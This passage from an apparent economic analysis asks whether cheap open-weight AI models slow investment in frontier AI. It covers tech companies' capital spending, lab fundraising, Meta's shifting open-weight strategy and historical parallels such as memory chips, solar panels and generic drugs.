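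| OpenAI's valuation | 157 | 300 | 500 | 852 | – | 1,250 |
| Anthropic's valuation | 18 | 62 | 183 | 965 | – | 1,500 |

Some of these figures are not strictly comparable. Microsoft's plans run from July to June, while the $118 billion is for the calendar year. Meta published its first figure for 2025 after the release of R1 but three days before the crash. Amazon's $200 billion figure dates from February 2026, so Amazon may have decided on part of its increase before K3. Alphabet and Meta raised their April figures by a combined $15–20 billion in July.

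Plans for 2027 are larger still. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Analysts' average forecast for Alphabet alone had reached about $257 billion by July, according to 金融界's *谷歌(GOOGL.US)Q2云营收暴涨82%，资本支出却要飙至2050亿美元，史上首次负现金流吓坏市场* (2026). Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars together. At the end of July, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for those four and Oracle to $1.1 trillion, from an earlier $950 billion. Some of that increase probably came before K3, since Ji and Pedone cite a Morgan Stanley forecast of more than $1 trillion the day after the launch.

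### What the labs could raise

Investors continued to back Anthropic after K3's launch. Six days after the launch, the chipmaker AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as part of a chip supply deal, and Anthropic's record stock market listing in November valued it at about one and a half times its May valuation. Anthropic and OpenAI depend more on outside investors than the cloud companies do, so they would be expected to suffer first if cheap open-weight models slowed investment.

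OpenAI's autumn round looks more like what Lambert predicted. By mid-November the company had raised only about half of the $30 billion it wanted, at a lower valuation than it had hoped for. The lower valuation did little harm by itself, since selling $30 billion of shares would have given new investors 2.4% of the company instead of 2.1%. The shortfall of about $15 billion matters more because it reduced what OpenAI could spend.

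Open models may have contributed to the fall in AI stocks that led OpenAI to scale back its round, but higher interest rates, doubts about AI profits and Anthropic's enormous listing, which competed for the same investors' money, may have too. Open models also threaten both labs, so it is hard to use them to explain why OpenAI's round was weak while its closest rival's listing set a record.

### Why rising capex doesn't refute the slowdown argument

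Ball wrote that open models deter capital spending, meaning that companies would have spent more without them. That could still be true even though spending went up.

The four companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, but that total doesn't show whether open models raised or lowered their spending, because nobody can observe what they would have spent without R1 and K3. If they would have spent $900 billion had nobody published a strong open model, then open models cut spending by $170 billion, even though it grew by more than three-quarters in a year. If they would have spent only $650 billion, open models added $80 billion.

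Researchers usually estimate an event's effect by comparing the group it affected with a similar group it did not. No such comparison group exists for R1 and K3, because every frontier lab and cloud company faced each release at the same time. Several other things also changed while open models were improving, which makes the effect of the releases harder to isolate.

Demand grew rapidly, largely because of agents. Alphabet's models processed about 22 billion tokens a minute for outside developers in July 2026, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Growth of 38% in three months could make a substantial loss of business to open models hard to see.

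Higher interest rates have made data centers more expensive to finance. The US government paid 4.56% to borrow for ten years in mid-July, up from 3.97% before the war with Iran began in February. If companies cut spending in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether interest rates or cheap competitors were the reason.

Shortages of computing capacity and electricity may be the most important complication. Alphabet was so short of capacity that it agreed to rent chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. In November 2025, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said the company's main problem was a lack of power rather than a surplus of computing, and that it could end up with chips it couldn't plug in.

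Suppose suppliers can deliver only $730 billion of chips and buildings a year. The companies would want to buy $1 trillion worth without open models and $800 billion worth with them, so they spend $730 billion either way. Open models have eliminated $200 billion of demand, but the only visible effect is a shorter waiting list. Spending would start to fall only if demand dropped by another $70 billion or suppliers caught up. Shortages also raise prices, so some of the growth in capex probably pays for more expensive parts rather than more computing.

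Long contracts add to the delay, because a company can't quickly stop spending it has committed to when investors change their minds. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026.

Capex is also a poor measure of spending on training, because the same data centers run models for customers, and open models need chips too. Suppose that of every $100 of capex, $40 pays for training and $60 for inference. If cheap open models led labs to halve their training and doubled AI use, training would fall to $20 and inference would rise to $120. Capex would rise by 40% while investment in better models fell by half. Ball would then be wrong about capex but right that open models slow frontier development. The Decoder notes that demand for computing rose after R1 as reasoning models became popular, and that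 DeepSeek's models contributed to the increase.

This means that capex totals can't show whether cheap open-weight models slow investment, but it isn't evidence that they do. The totals do rule out a stronger claim that some people made in January 2025, that a good, cheap open model would end the building boom.

### Signs of tighter money

The boom has used up most of the cash that the largest companies generate. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, it was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

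These companies therefore borrow more. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies' AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with good credit ratings (Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026)). Their potential exposure, including existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, is slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

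The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a lab that then buys its chips. If one company gets into trouble, its suppliers, lenders and shareholders may all lose money at once, even though they appear to be separate businesses.

The Bank attributes recent swings in share prices partly to uncertainty about how fast companies can build data centers and how much AI investment will eventually earn. Its summary doesn't mention cheap open models when explaining these swings, though they are an obvious reason to doubt future earnings. It discusses open-weight models as a growing source of cyber and operational risk.

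CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026) comes closer to making the connection, reporting that Google faces growing pressure from Chinese open models as businesses try to control their AI bills. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, says in the article that Alphabet's returns on AI must now beat its rising borrowing costs, but he blames interest rates and tight supply, not open models.

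Companies with more debt and less cash ran into trouble earlier. In November 2025, CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy chips and rents them out, lowered its revenue forecast, blaming a developer that was late in finishing a data center. Its shares fell sharply. The next month, the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl would not fund a $10 billion data center in Michigan that Oracle planned to use for OpenAI, amid concern about Oracle's debts. Oracle replied that its development partner had chosen a different investor and that the project was on schedule.

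Neither case shows investors leaving because of competition from open models. The explanations in both cases were late construction and too much debt. Open models could still make such problems worse, since Oracle's lenders are relying on OpenAI to pay its bills for many years.

### Better tests

The terms of a funding round are more informative than capex totals, especially if a strong open model appears during the negotiations. Anthropic's early 2025 round is the best example so far, and it counts against the argument that cheap open models slow investment. OpenAI's smaller 2026 round would support that argument if the investors who stayed out cited open competition as the reason.

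Bond prices could show within hours that lenders had changed their minds. Broadcom protects part of the debt that finances Anthropic's chips, and lenders wanted 2.75 percentage points more interest on the unprotected part than on most of the protected part. A general rise in interest rates would affect both parts, but doubts about Anthropic's ability to pay should mostly affect the unprotected part. If the gap widened after a strong open-weight release and stayed wide, lenders would probably be expecting lower profits from closed models. The unprotected lenders are also last in line for repayment, so the gap reflects more than doubts about Anthropic's customers.

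Anthropic's shares now allow a similar test, which was impossible when R1 and K3 came out. When the next strong open model is released, investors who believe the slowdown argument should sell Anthropic and keep companies that can rent chips to anybody. If Nvidia and the cloud companies fall as much as Anthropic, the market is probably worried about demand for computing, as it seems to have been in January 2025. The test requires a model that is better than expected, because share prices will already reflect steady progress.

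Canceled projects would be the most direct evidence that cheap open models slow investment, but only if the reason is known. No frontier lab has yet canceled a training run and named open models as the reason. In February 2025, a month after R1, analysts at TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped leases on a couple of hundred megawatts of data center capacity. Although the timing fits the slowdown argument, the analysts later attributed much of Microsoft's pullback to its decision not to support some of OpenAI's additional training work, which OpenAI could take to other suppliers. 01.AI stopped training very large models that winter, but it was far from the frontier.

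## Why Meta and others give models away while spending more

Meta plans $135–145 billion of capital spending in 2026, yet it has given away the weights of most of its language models. A company that depended on selling model access could hardly afford to do that, but Meta earns almost all of its money from advertising. Several other supporters of open-weight models earn theirs from chips or cloud computing. Cheap models can increase these companies' profits, so falling model prices don't have to reduce their spending.

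### How a free model can pay for itself

Two products are complements if people use them together, as drivers use cars and gasoline. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. In *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on his blog Joel on Software, the programmer Joel Spolsky wrote that smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements, so that many suppliers compete to sell them at close to cost. Microsoft, for example, licensed its operating system to IBM but kept the right to license it to other computer makers. Competition among those makers lowered computer prices, so people bought more computers and Microsoft sold more copies of its system.

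The same reasoning can justify training a model that earns nothing. Suppose customers need both a model and computing power to run it. One lab sells the only good model, and serving another customer costs it nothing. One cloud company sells the computing power, which costs it $2 per customer to provide. If a customer's total bill is P dollars, (14 − P) million customers buy. In the middle column, neither company could earn more by changing only its own price.

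| | Lab sells the model | Model is free |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the model | $4 | $0 |
| Price of computing | $6 | $8 |
| Customer's total bill | $10 | $8 |
| Customers | 4 million | 6 million |
| Lab's profit before training | $16 million | $0 |
| Cloud company's profit before training | $16 million | $36 million |

A free model adds $20 million to the cloud company's profit, because the company gains two million customers and charges each customer more. The company would pay up to $20 million to train and publish a model as good as the lab's. The lab would pay at most $16 million to train the same model, because that is the most it can earn from selling it. A company that sells the right complement can therefore justify a larger training run than one that sells models.

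The cloud company gains this much only because it has no competitors. If several cloud companies undercut each other until the price of computing fell to $2, customers would get the whole benefit of the free model and none of the companies would have a reason to pay for it. The cloud company would gain the same $20 million if somebody else published the model, so it would rather let others pay.

A company may also give a product away to avoid depending on somebody else's. Gee (2026), in *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI*, calls this "layer defense" and gives Google's Android as an example. The iPhone had put Apple between Google and people searching on their phones, so Apple could charge Google for access to them. Google responded by giving phone makers a free operating system and sharing advertising revenue with them.

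### Meta's releases and its spending

Meta gave the first Llama model to researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights online within days. In July, Meta made Llama 2 available for research and commercial use (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate license, which affected few companies besides Meta's largest rivals.

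A year later, Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version came close to the best closed models of the time. Mark Zuckerberg explained the decision in an open letter, writing that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so releasing Llama didn't undercut its revenue or its ability to invest in research "like it does for closed providers" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also expected competition to be so intense that publishing any one model wouldn't give away much of an advantage.

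Zuckerberg also made a defensive argument in the letter. He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's closed AI in the same way. In *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms*, Wallace (2026) connects that experience to Zuckerberg's current spending on AI.

The policy changed after Llama 4, which disappointed developers in April 2025. Meta later admitted that it had used specially tuned, unreleased versions to raise the model's test scores, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg set up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, and wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026, the division released Muse Spark, Meta's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta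 began selling access to its models that summer with Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes this as a move from offering an open alternative to OpenAI to offering a cheap one.

Meta returned to open weights within weeks. On August 10, it released Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to release Muse Spark 1.2, its best model at the time. Zuckerberg argued in an essay that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that the United States should help its open models compete instead of restricting Chinese ones. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum because its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

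In October, Meta released Muse Wonder, its first model at the frontier, and kept the weights private. Three days later, it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) gives the model's size as 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. The model fits on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Its license has "limited commercial terms" that let many, but not all, developers use it for free.

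The table shows Meta's capital spending for the year of each step. The 2026 figures are the company's forecasts as of the end of the month.

| Date | What Meta did | Capex for the year, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| February and July 2023 | Released Llama and Llama 2 | 28 |
| July 2024 | Published Llama 3.1, with Zuckerberg's letter | 39 |
| April 2025 | Published Llama 4 | 72 |
| July 2025 | Announced more caution about open releases | 72 |
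| April 2026 | Released Muse Spark without weights | 125–145 |
| July 2026 | Sold access to Muse Spark 1.1 | 130–145 |
| August 2026 | Published Muse Glimmer | 130–145 |
| October 2026 | Kept Muse Wonder closed, published Muse Spark Open | 135–145 |

Meta made much of this commitment before it knew whether the new division would succeed. Zuckerberg said on the podcast Cheeky Pint (*Muse Wonder*, 2026) that at the end of 2025 he was preparing to write a check for $100 billion or $200 billion without having seen the models. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's finance chief warned him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

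### Why Meta could pay, and why it closed its best model

Meta's yearly capex grew about fivefold between 2023 and 2026, even though it gave away most of its models and prices for a given level of capability collapsed. In 2025, its operations brought in $115.8 billion in cash, $43.6 billion more than it spent on capex. Much of the equipment also earns money without any model sales, because Meta uses AI to choose which posts and ads people see. An analyst quoted by Newsday saw the 26% revenue growth in the third quarter of 2025 as a sign that this was working.

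That also makes Meta's capex a poor measure of its spending on frontier models, since some of the increase would have made sense for its advertising business alone. But Meta did train Muse Wonder, and it didn't have to show investors first that model sales would repay the cost.

Advertising no longer covers all of Meta's spending. In the third quarter of 2026, capex was $34.9 billion and free cash flow was -$2.1 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). Capex therefore took about 106% of the cash from operations, up from 62% in 2025. Investors can now ask harder questions about what the money will earn. Even so, Meta's shares rose more than 5% after the results, because revenue growth and interest in the new AI products encouraged investors.

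Meta closed its best models as these costs rose, which suggests that there is a limit to what it will give away. But the cost of a finished model can't explain the decision by itself, because Meta has spent the money whether or not it publishes the weights. The decision depends on how much Meta could earn by keeping them private. Publishing a frontier model now means giving up a share of a much larger market than it did in July 2024, when Zuckerberg wrote his letter. OpenAI was then on course for less than $4 billion of revenue that year, and Anthropic for far less. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion.

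Economists have found signs of a similar limit. Jamison and Yu cite Habibi's finding that the incentive to publish a model may decline as its quality approaches the frontier. They also cite Leisten (2025), in which publishing a model is profitable if the developer earns enough from complementary services such as hosting. Meta has few such services. Patience points out that it has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell Muse Wonder, and that its own open model will be good enough for many of the buyers it needs.

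Wang has given other reasons for keeping Muse Wonder closed, security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Those may be sincere. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing it, and a stronger model might need more. A new research team and embarrassment over Llama 4 could also have changed the policy without any calculation about revenue. But the commercial explanation fits the timing best, since Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 only when it had something better to sell.

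Meta's agents may give it another reason to keep control of its models. Wallace notes that Zuckerberg and Wang want Muse to do people's shopping, which could disrupt the advertising that pays for it. If an agent chooses someone's shoes, shoe companies have less reason to pay for ads in that person's feed. AI would then be partly a substitute for Meta's main product, and Meta would want to keep the income from the agent.

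Meta's training runs don't depend on high model prices, which weakens the slowdown argument. But its open models and cheap paid ones help lower the prices OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, which supports it. If model sales became unprofitable, frontier research might shift toward companies like Meta and Google rather than end. Total spending would still fall if those companies didn't make up for what the stand-alone labs cut.

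### Chips, clouds and labs without another business

Nvidia sells most of the chips that run AI models, so its position is similar to that of the cloud company in the example. Gee reports that Nvidia has committed $26 billion to open-weight models. Its gross margin is about 75%, so this investment would pay for itself if it led to about $35 billion in extra chip sales.

Gee argues that every dollar a closed lab charges for its model is a dollar not spent on chips. That is doubtful, because a lab like Anthropic spends more than half of its revenue on computing. If a customer switched to an open model and spent the savings on something else, demand for chips could fall.

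Nvidia has a better reason to want many developers and hosts. The largest AI companies can design their own chips or, like Anthropic, run their models on Google's. A small company that hosts open models will usually buy or rent the chips on the market, which are mostly Nvidia's. Nvidia would be unlikely to spend $26 billion on open models if it expected them to shrink total demand for data centers, so the spending suggests that it disagrees with Ball's claim about capex. The spending doesn't show whether Nvidia expects open models to reduce frontier training, because the company earns as much from a chip that runs an open model as from one that trains a closed model.

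Microsoft has mixed interests. It gains from strong open models, mostly without training them, because it rents computing power to companies that run them and because cheaper models lower the cost of the AI features in its own software. But it also owned about 27% of OpenAI after the lab reorganized in October 2025, so each dollar of profit that OpenAI lost to open models would cost Microsoft about 27 cents. Microsoft could recover that loss if the same models brought enough business to its cloud. Patience describes a new Microsoft chip for inference and a small model that decides which larger model should handle each request. Both would make Microsoft less dependent on Nvidia and OpenAI.

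Alibaba trains its own open models, the Qwen family, and sells cloud computing to the companies that use them. But it can't keep all of the benefit, because an American company can download the weights and run them without paying Alibaba. Airbnb, as Gee notes, chose Qwen over ChatGPT for its customer service agent. Like Meta, Alibaba gave away strong models but held back the one it could charge most for. It kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed when it released it in September 2025.

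Moonshot and DeepSeek are the hardest to explain because they sell access to the same models they publish. Spolsky criticized the computer company Sun for something similar. Sun supported free software to help sell its computers, but it also promoted Java, a programming language that let programs run on any company's computers. Spolsky asked what Sun would have left to sell once both hardware and software were commodities. If anyone can host Moonshot's Kimi K3, Moonshot has to profit from inference while competing with companies that didn't pay to train the model.

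Giving its models away brings Moonshot publicity, which helps it raise money. While it is short of chips, it loses few sales to other hosts, because it could not serve most of those customers itself. As it gets more chips, each customer who uses another host will become a lost sale.

In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called open source more a cultural practice than a commercial one and said it helped attract talented people. He also thought secrecy gave only a temporary advantage when technology was changing so quickly. That view was easier to hold while his hedge fund was funding DeepSeek. The company now has outside investors, who may want to know how it will earn their money back.

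### Who signed the open letter

On July 24, 2026, eight days after Moonshot released K3, a group of American technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. They argued that businesses should be able to use cheap, specialized models for ordinary work and keep frontier models for the hardest problems, instead of "paying frontier-model prices for every task". They also called distillation a widely used and mostly legitimate technique.

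The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* counts 25 signatories on the first day, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend. Willison reports 235 by August 2 and says Microsoft organized the effort. The table groups some of the signatories by how they make money.

| Business | Signatories | What cheaper models do for them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | More companies need chips |
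| Cloud computing and hosting | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave, Fireworks | More models to run for customers |
| Products that use AI | DoorDash, Uber, Spotify | Lower costs |
| Open models | Mistral, Arcee AI, Reflection | More competition, but fewer legal obstacles to their own releases |
| Closed models | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX | Lower prices for what they sell |

Most of the signatories would gain from cheaper models. Google and SpaceX sell closed models but also rent out computing, so they have something to gain too. OpenAI is the clearest exception, since it depends on revenue from its closed models. But the letter didn't oblige anyone to publish weights, and OpenAI had already published two smaller open models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Signing also spared it the criticism Anthropic received for staying out.

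Bill Gurley of the venture capital firm Benchmark said that Anthropic hadn't signed because open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". His own firm was an early investor in Fireworks, which hosts open models. Dario Amodei has long argued that a developer can't withdraw a dangerous model after publishing it. The Next Web described that position as coherent but very convenient for Anthropic.

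To sign the letter, Anthropic would also have had to defend distillation, a technique it believed a competitor had used against it. The letter warned policymakers against sweeping restrictions on distillation, and the White House had accused Moonshot of using the outputs of Anthropic's Fable to build K3.

The signatories want open models, but few of them train models anywhere near the frontier, and their letter didn't explain who would cover the cost. They did ask policymakers to expand access to computing for startups and researchers and to invest in shared data sets and tools, which would move some of the cost to taxpayers.

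### Who would keep paying for near-frontier open models

The slowdown argument depends on a steady supply of open models only a few months behind the best closed ones, but companies that benefit from open models have a reason to wait for somebody else to fund them. Suppose a near-frontier model costs $5 billion, and ten companies would each gain $1 billion from its release. Together they would gain twice what it costs, but none would pay for it alone. They would have to share the cost, or one company would have to gain at least $5 billion by itself. Nvidia is the most likely to gain that much because of its large share of the chip market.

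Even Nvidia's $26 billion budget would pay for few models if costs kept rising. It would cover 26 at $1 billion each, including research, but only five at $5 billion each. Nvidia also needs its open models only to be good enough that businesses want to run them, not to match Fable or Astra. A model a year behind might be good enough while leaving closed labs plenty of time to earn a return.

Gee writes that this strategy requires money from a neighboring business, a judgment that a free product is worth more to the company than one it could sell, and continued commitment. Meta's judgment changed within two years of Zuckerberg's letter, and it introduced the closed Muse Spark in April 2026. Other developers kept releasing open-weight models, however. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 that same month and K3 in July. As long as one capable developer keeps publishing, closed labs get little relief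 from competition when others stop.

But if companies close their models because of rising costs, several could do so at about the same time. Moonshot and DeepSeek would be under the most pressure because they have no advertising or chip business to pay for training. For them to keep their models open, their investors would have to accept low returns, or the Chinese state would have to pay for strategic reasons.

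Meta's October releases point to a compromise in which a company sells its newest model and publishes the previous one. Muse Spark 1.2 was on sale by August 10 and its weights were public on October 15, so the delay could be as short as two or three months. But that model was never at the frontier. Meta itself called it the most capable American open-weight model, a comparison that excludes Kimi K3. Muse Wonder is a frontier model, so what Meta does with its weights once a successor is ready will better show whether an advertising company will keep the lag between closed and open models short.

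## Research spending in industries where prices collapsed

Companies in other research-heavy industries have also competed with products that were free or cost a fraction of the old price. If the slowdown argument holds generally, these companies should have cut research, and their best products should have improved more slowly. The histories of memory chips, solar panels, optical networks, prescription drugs and web browsers show how far prices fell, what happened to research and who paid for it afterward. Studies of thousands of manufacturers that faced cheap Chinese imports provide a broader test.

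### Memory chips

DRAM, the working memory in computers, is close to a pure commodity because chips from different makers follow the same standards. In the mid-2000s makers built too many factories, and the price of a common chip fell from about $6 to about $1 during 2007. The financial crisis then reduced demand. The German maker Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009. Japan's Elpida did the same in February 2012, after another price collapse. The American company Micron bought Elpida the next year.

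Micron cut its research spending by 22%, from $805 million in its 2007 fiscal year to $624 million in 2010. By 2014 it was spending $1.37 billion, partly because it had bought Elpida. By then, Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix made more than 90% of the world's DRAM, and they could keep up their research in bad years. In its 2023 fiscal year, Micron's revenue fell by half and it lost $5.8 billion, but it still spent $3.1 billion on research, the same as the year before.

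DRAM kept improving, though more slowly. The capacity of the largest standard chips quadrupled about every three years into the 1990s, but took three to five years to double in the 2010s. The main reason is probably that DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor that is hard to shrink further. Some of Qimonda's research also survived the company's collapse. In 2008 it announced a design that saved space by burying part of each cell's wiring in the silicon, and the surviving makers later used similar designs.

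Governments tried to rescue two chipmakers. The German state of Saxony agreed to join a €325 million rescue of Qimonda, which came too late, and a Japanese state bank put 30 billion yen into Elpida in 2009. Neither company survived, and the remaining makers paid for later research out of chip sales.

Intel stopped making DRAM in 1985, after Japanese competitors had pushed the price below Intel's costs, and concentrated on microprocessors. Its total research spending rose from $195 million in 1985 to $228 million in 1986.

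Memory makers got some relief when Qimonda failed, because its chips disappeared from the market. If Moonshot failed, anyone could still download Kimi K3, and hosts would keep selling it for little more than the cost of inference. Closed labs would get relief only as K3 became outdated. A failed AI developer is also easier to replace than a failed memory maker. A new memory maker needs a factory that costs billions of dollars and manufacturing skills it can't learn by examining a competitor's chip, while a new AI developer can rent its chips and learn a good deal from a competitor's outputs.

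### Solar panels

The price of solar panels fell from about $4 per watt of capacity in 2008 to about 80 cents in 2012. A shortage of purified silicon had ended, European governments were cutting the subsidies that supported demand, and Chinese companies had built enormous factories with cheap loans and help from local governments. Newcomers could buy complete production lines from equipment suppliers instead of developing the technology themselves. Chinese firms now dominate almost every stage of production, as *Trailing the Market or Governing It?* (Nahm, 2023) describes.

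The American companies Evergreen Solar and Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011, and Germany's Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, followed in 2012. But research spending rose at some surviving companies. The American company First Solar spent $33 million on research in 2008, $140 million in 2011 and $132 million in 2012. *Photovoltaics* (2017), a study by the United Nations' patent agency, WIPO, also found that leading firms increased their research and patenting to gain an advantage over competitors as prices fell sharply.

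Record efficiencies for two types of solar cell, meaning the share of sunlight they turn into electricity, don't suggest that cheap panels slowed the best technology. First Solar makes thin-film panels from cadmium telluride instead of silicon, so Chinese competitors couldn't copy its product by buying a standard production line. The record for cadmium telluride cells rose from 17.3% in 2011 to 22.1% in 2016. The record for ordinary silicon cells stood at 25% for about 15 years until researchers broke it in 2014, and it has since passed 27%.

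Other designs did worse. Solyndra made tubes coated with a different thin film, which could compete only if silicon stayed expensive. It failed despite a $535 million federal loan guarantee. Thin-film panels of all kinds fell from about a sixth of the market in 2009 to about a twentieth a decade later.

Hart (2020) argues in *The Impact of China’s Production Surge on Innovation* that China's subsidies lowered prices but sacrificed promising alternatives to the standard silicon panel. ITIF (2020), the think tank that published his report, says he also blames China's policies for helping to destroy innovative companies elsewhere and for keeping new ones out. Worldwide patent applications for solar technology fell for several years after about 2011, which fits his account. But the loss of alternative designs is hard to measure, because efficiency records don't show what those designs might have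 achieved.

Evidence from European solar companies counts against Hart. In *Was the Trade War Justified?*, Andres (2022) found that companies facing more competition from Chinese imports innovated more. After the European Union imposed tariffs on Chinese panels, the companies with the largest existing stock of innovations became less innovative. Hart and Andres could both be right if competition made the surviving companies work harder but eliminated companies with unusual designs.

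Much of the later research took place in China, partly at public expense. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2024) compared Chinese cities that subsidized solar production with similar cities that didn't. The subsidies led to large increases in innovation, productivity and output. Chinese producers have since caused another collapse in panel prices, which fell by half in 2023 and by another 25% in 2024, according to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*.

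Solar panel buyers mostly want cheap electricity and will pay only a little extra for a more efficient panel. Many AI customers pay several times as much for a better model, so a frontier lab has more to gain from staying ahead than a panel maker did. The solar industry's loss of alternative designs may be a more useful comparison. A lab with a new kind of model might need years of funding before it could compete with a cheap, conventional open model. If investors stopped funding it before then, nobody would know how much progress had been lost.

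### Optical networks after 2000

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable because they expected traffic to grow much faster than it did. New equipment also let each fiber carry many more signals. The price of long-distance capacity on busy routes fell by roughly 90% in the few years after 2000. Many network owners went bankrupt, and the others nearly stopped buying equipment.

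The two leading North American telecom equipment makers, Lucent and Nortel, both cut their research spending. Lucent cut its research and development budget by 58%, from $3.52 billion in its 2001 fiscal year to $1.49 billion in 2003, while its revenue fell by about 60%. Nortel cut its budget from about $3.8 billion in 2000 to about $2.2 billion in 2002.

Progress in fiber capacity also slowed. Researchers first sent a trillion bits a second through a single fiber in 1996 and reached about 11 trillion in 2001. The record was only 14 trillion in 2006, but it rose to about 100 trillion in 2011. The slowdown had other causes besides smaller budgets. Further progress needed a new way of encoding light that depended on faster chips, and companies had little reason to get more out of each fiber when most of the fiber they had already laid was unused.

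Nortel continued some of this research despite the cuts. In 2008 it sold the first commercial system to use the new encoding method at 40 billion bits a second on one color of light. It filed for bankruptcy the following January, and a smaller American competitor, Ciena, bought its optical business for about $770 million and kept developing the technology. Lucent had merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Ciena and the merged company, Alcatel-Lucent, paid for later research out of sales.

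Telecom equipment is the clearest case of falling prices leading to less research and slower progress, but the cause was that Lucent's and Nortel's customers ran out of money, not that rivals sold cheap copies of their products. Lucent had also lent its customers billions of dollars to buy its equipment, much as AI chipmakers now invest in labs that buy their chips, so it lost money on loans as well as sales. The closest parallel in AI would be a collapse in demand for computing, or in the borrowing that pays for data centers, which could happen even if nobody published another open model.

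### Branded drugs facing generics

According to the US Food and Drug Administration, two competing generic makers typically cut the price to less than half of the brand's earlier price, and six or more cut it by about 95%. Generics' share of American prescriptions rose from 43% in 1996 to 72% in 2008.

In *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins (2014) examined how drug companies responded to generic competition between 1998 and 2010. They divided medicine into 126 markets, such as beta blockers and cholesterol drugs, and counted the new compounds each company began testing in the laboratory or in first human trials in each market. They measured generic competition as generics' share of doses in a market, leaving out competing brands.

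When that share rose by 10%, for example from 50% to 55%, the company started about 6.7% fewer new drugs in the same market. Other statistical methods gave declines of 3% to 14%. The number of new drugs that were the first of their kind fell by almost as much as the number of other new drugs, so companies weren't only giving up minor variations on old medicines.

A company that had run out of ideas could show the same pattern even if competition had no effect. Its old drugs would lose their patents with nothing new to replace them, so generics would gain market share as its research shrank. Branstetter and colleagues therefore looked at competition from legal challenges to patents still in force. These challenges rose from one in 1994 to 230 in 2010, largely because of changes in law and court practice that had little to do with any company's research. This method gave the largest estimates,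 declines of 12.5% to 13.9%.

Two further checks support the result. Generic competition had no significant effect on drugs already in later trials, which companies tend to finish because they have spent so much on them. It also had no significant effect on drugs for epilepsy, depression and psychosis, conditions for which doctors are reluctant to change a patient's medicine.

But the total number of new drugs in early development rose, and members of the American industry's main trade association increased their research spending from $21 billion in 1998 to $51 billion in 2010. Companies moved toward markets with fewer generics, and toward biologics, which are drugs made from living cells. No generic version of a biologic could reach American patients through a simplified approval process in those years. Patients and insurers paid for the new research through the prices of patented drugs.

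Companies with the best records of developing drugs in a market hardly reacted to generics there. Weaker ones accounted for most of the decline. Across whole markets, a 10% rise in generic competition reduced new drugs by only about 1.1%, though that estimate was less certain. Other companies may have made up for part of what the affected ones cut. The study left out research companies with no drug on sale yet, which most resemble a young AI lab funded by investors.

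Drug companies could move their research to products that competitors couldn't legally copy. A brand-name drug usually has the American market to itself for more than a decade before generics arrive, whereas an open model catches up with a closed one in about four months. AI labs can't move to work that patents would protect, but they can favor areas where open models are further behind, such as cybersecurity, or keep their best models for their own use. Generic competition might therefore reduce research less than open models would.

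If labs treat early and late research as drug companies treat early and late clinical trials, they will finish training runs that are nearly complete and cut test runs and basic research first. That early work accounts for most of a lab's research computing, and outsiders rarely hear about it.

### Web browsers

Netscape charged businesses about $49 for a copy of Navigator, the leading web browser of the mid-1990s. Microsoft began giving Internet Explorer away in 1995 and included it with Windows, and Netscape had to make its browser free in January 1998. AOL agreed to buy Netscape later that year.

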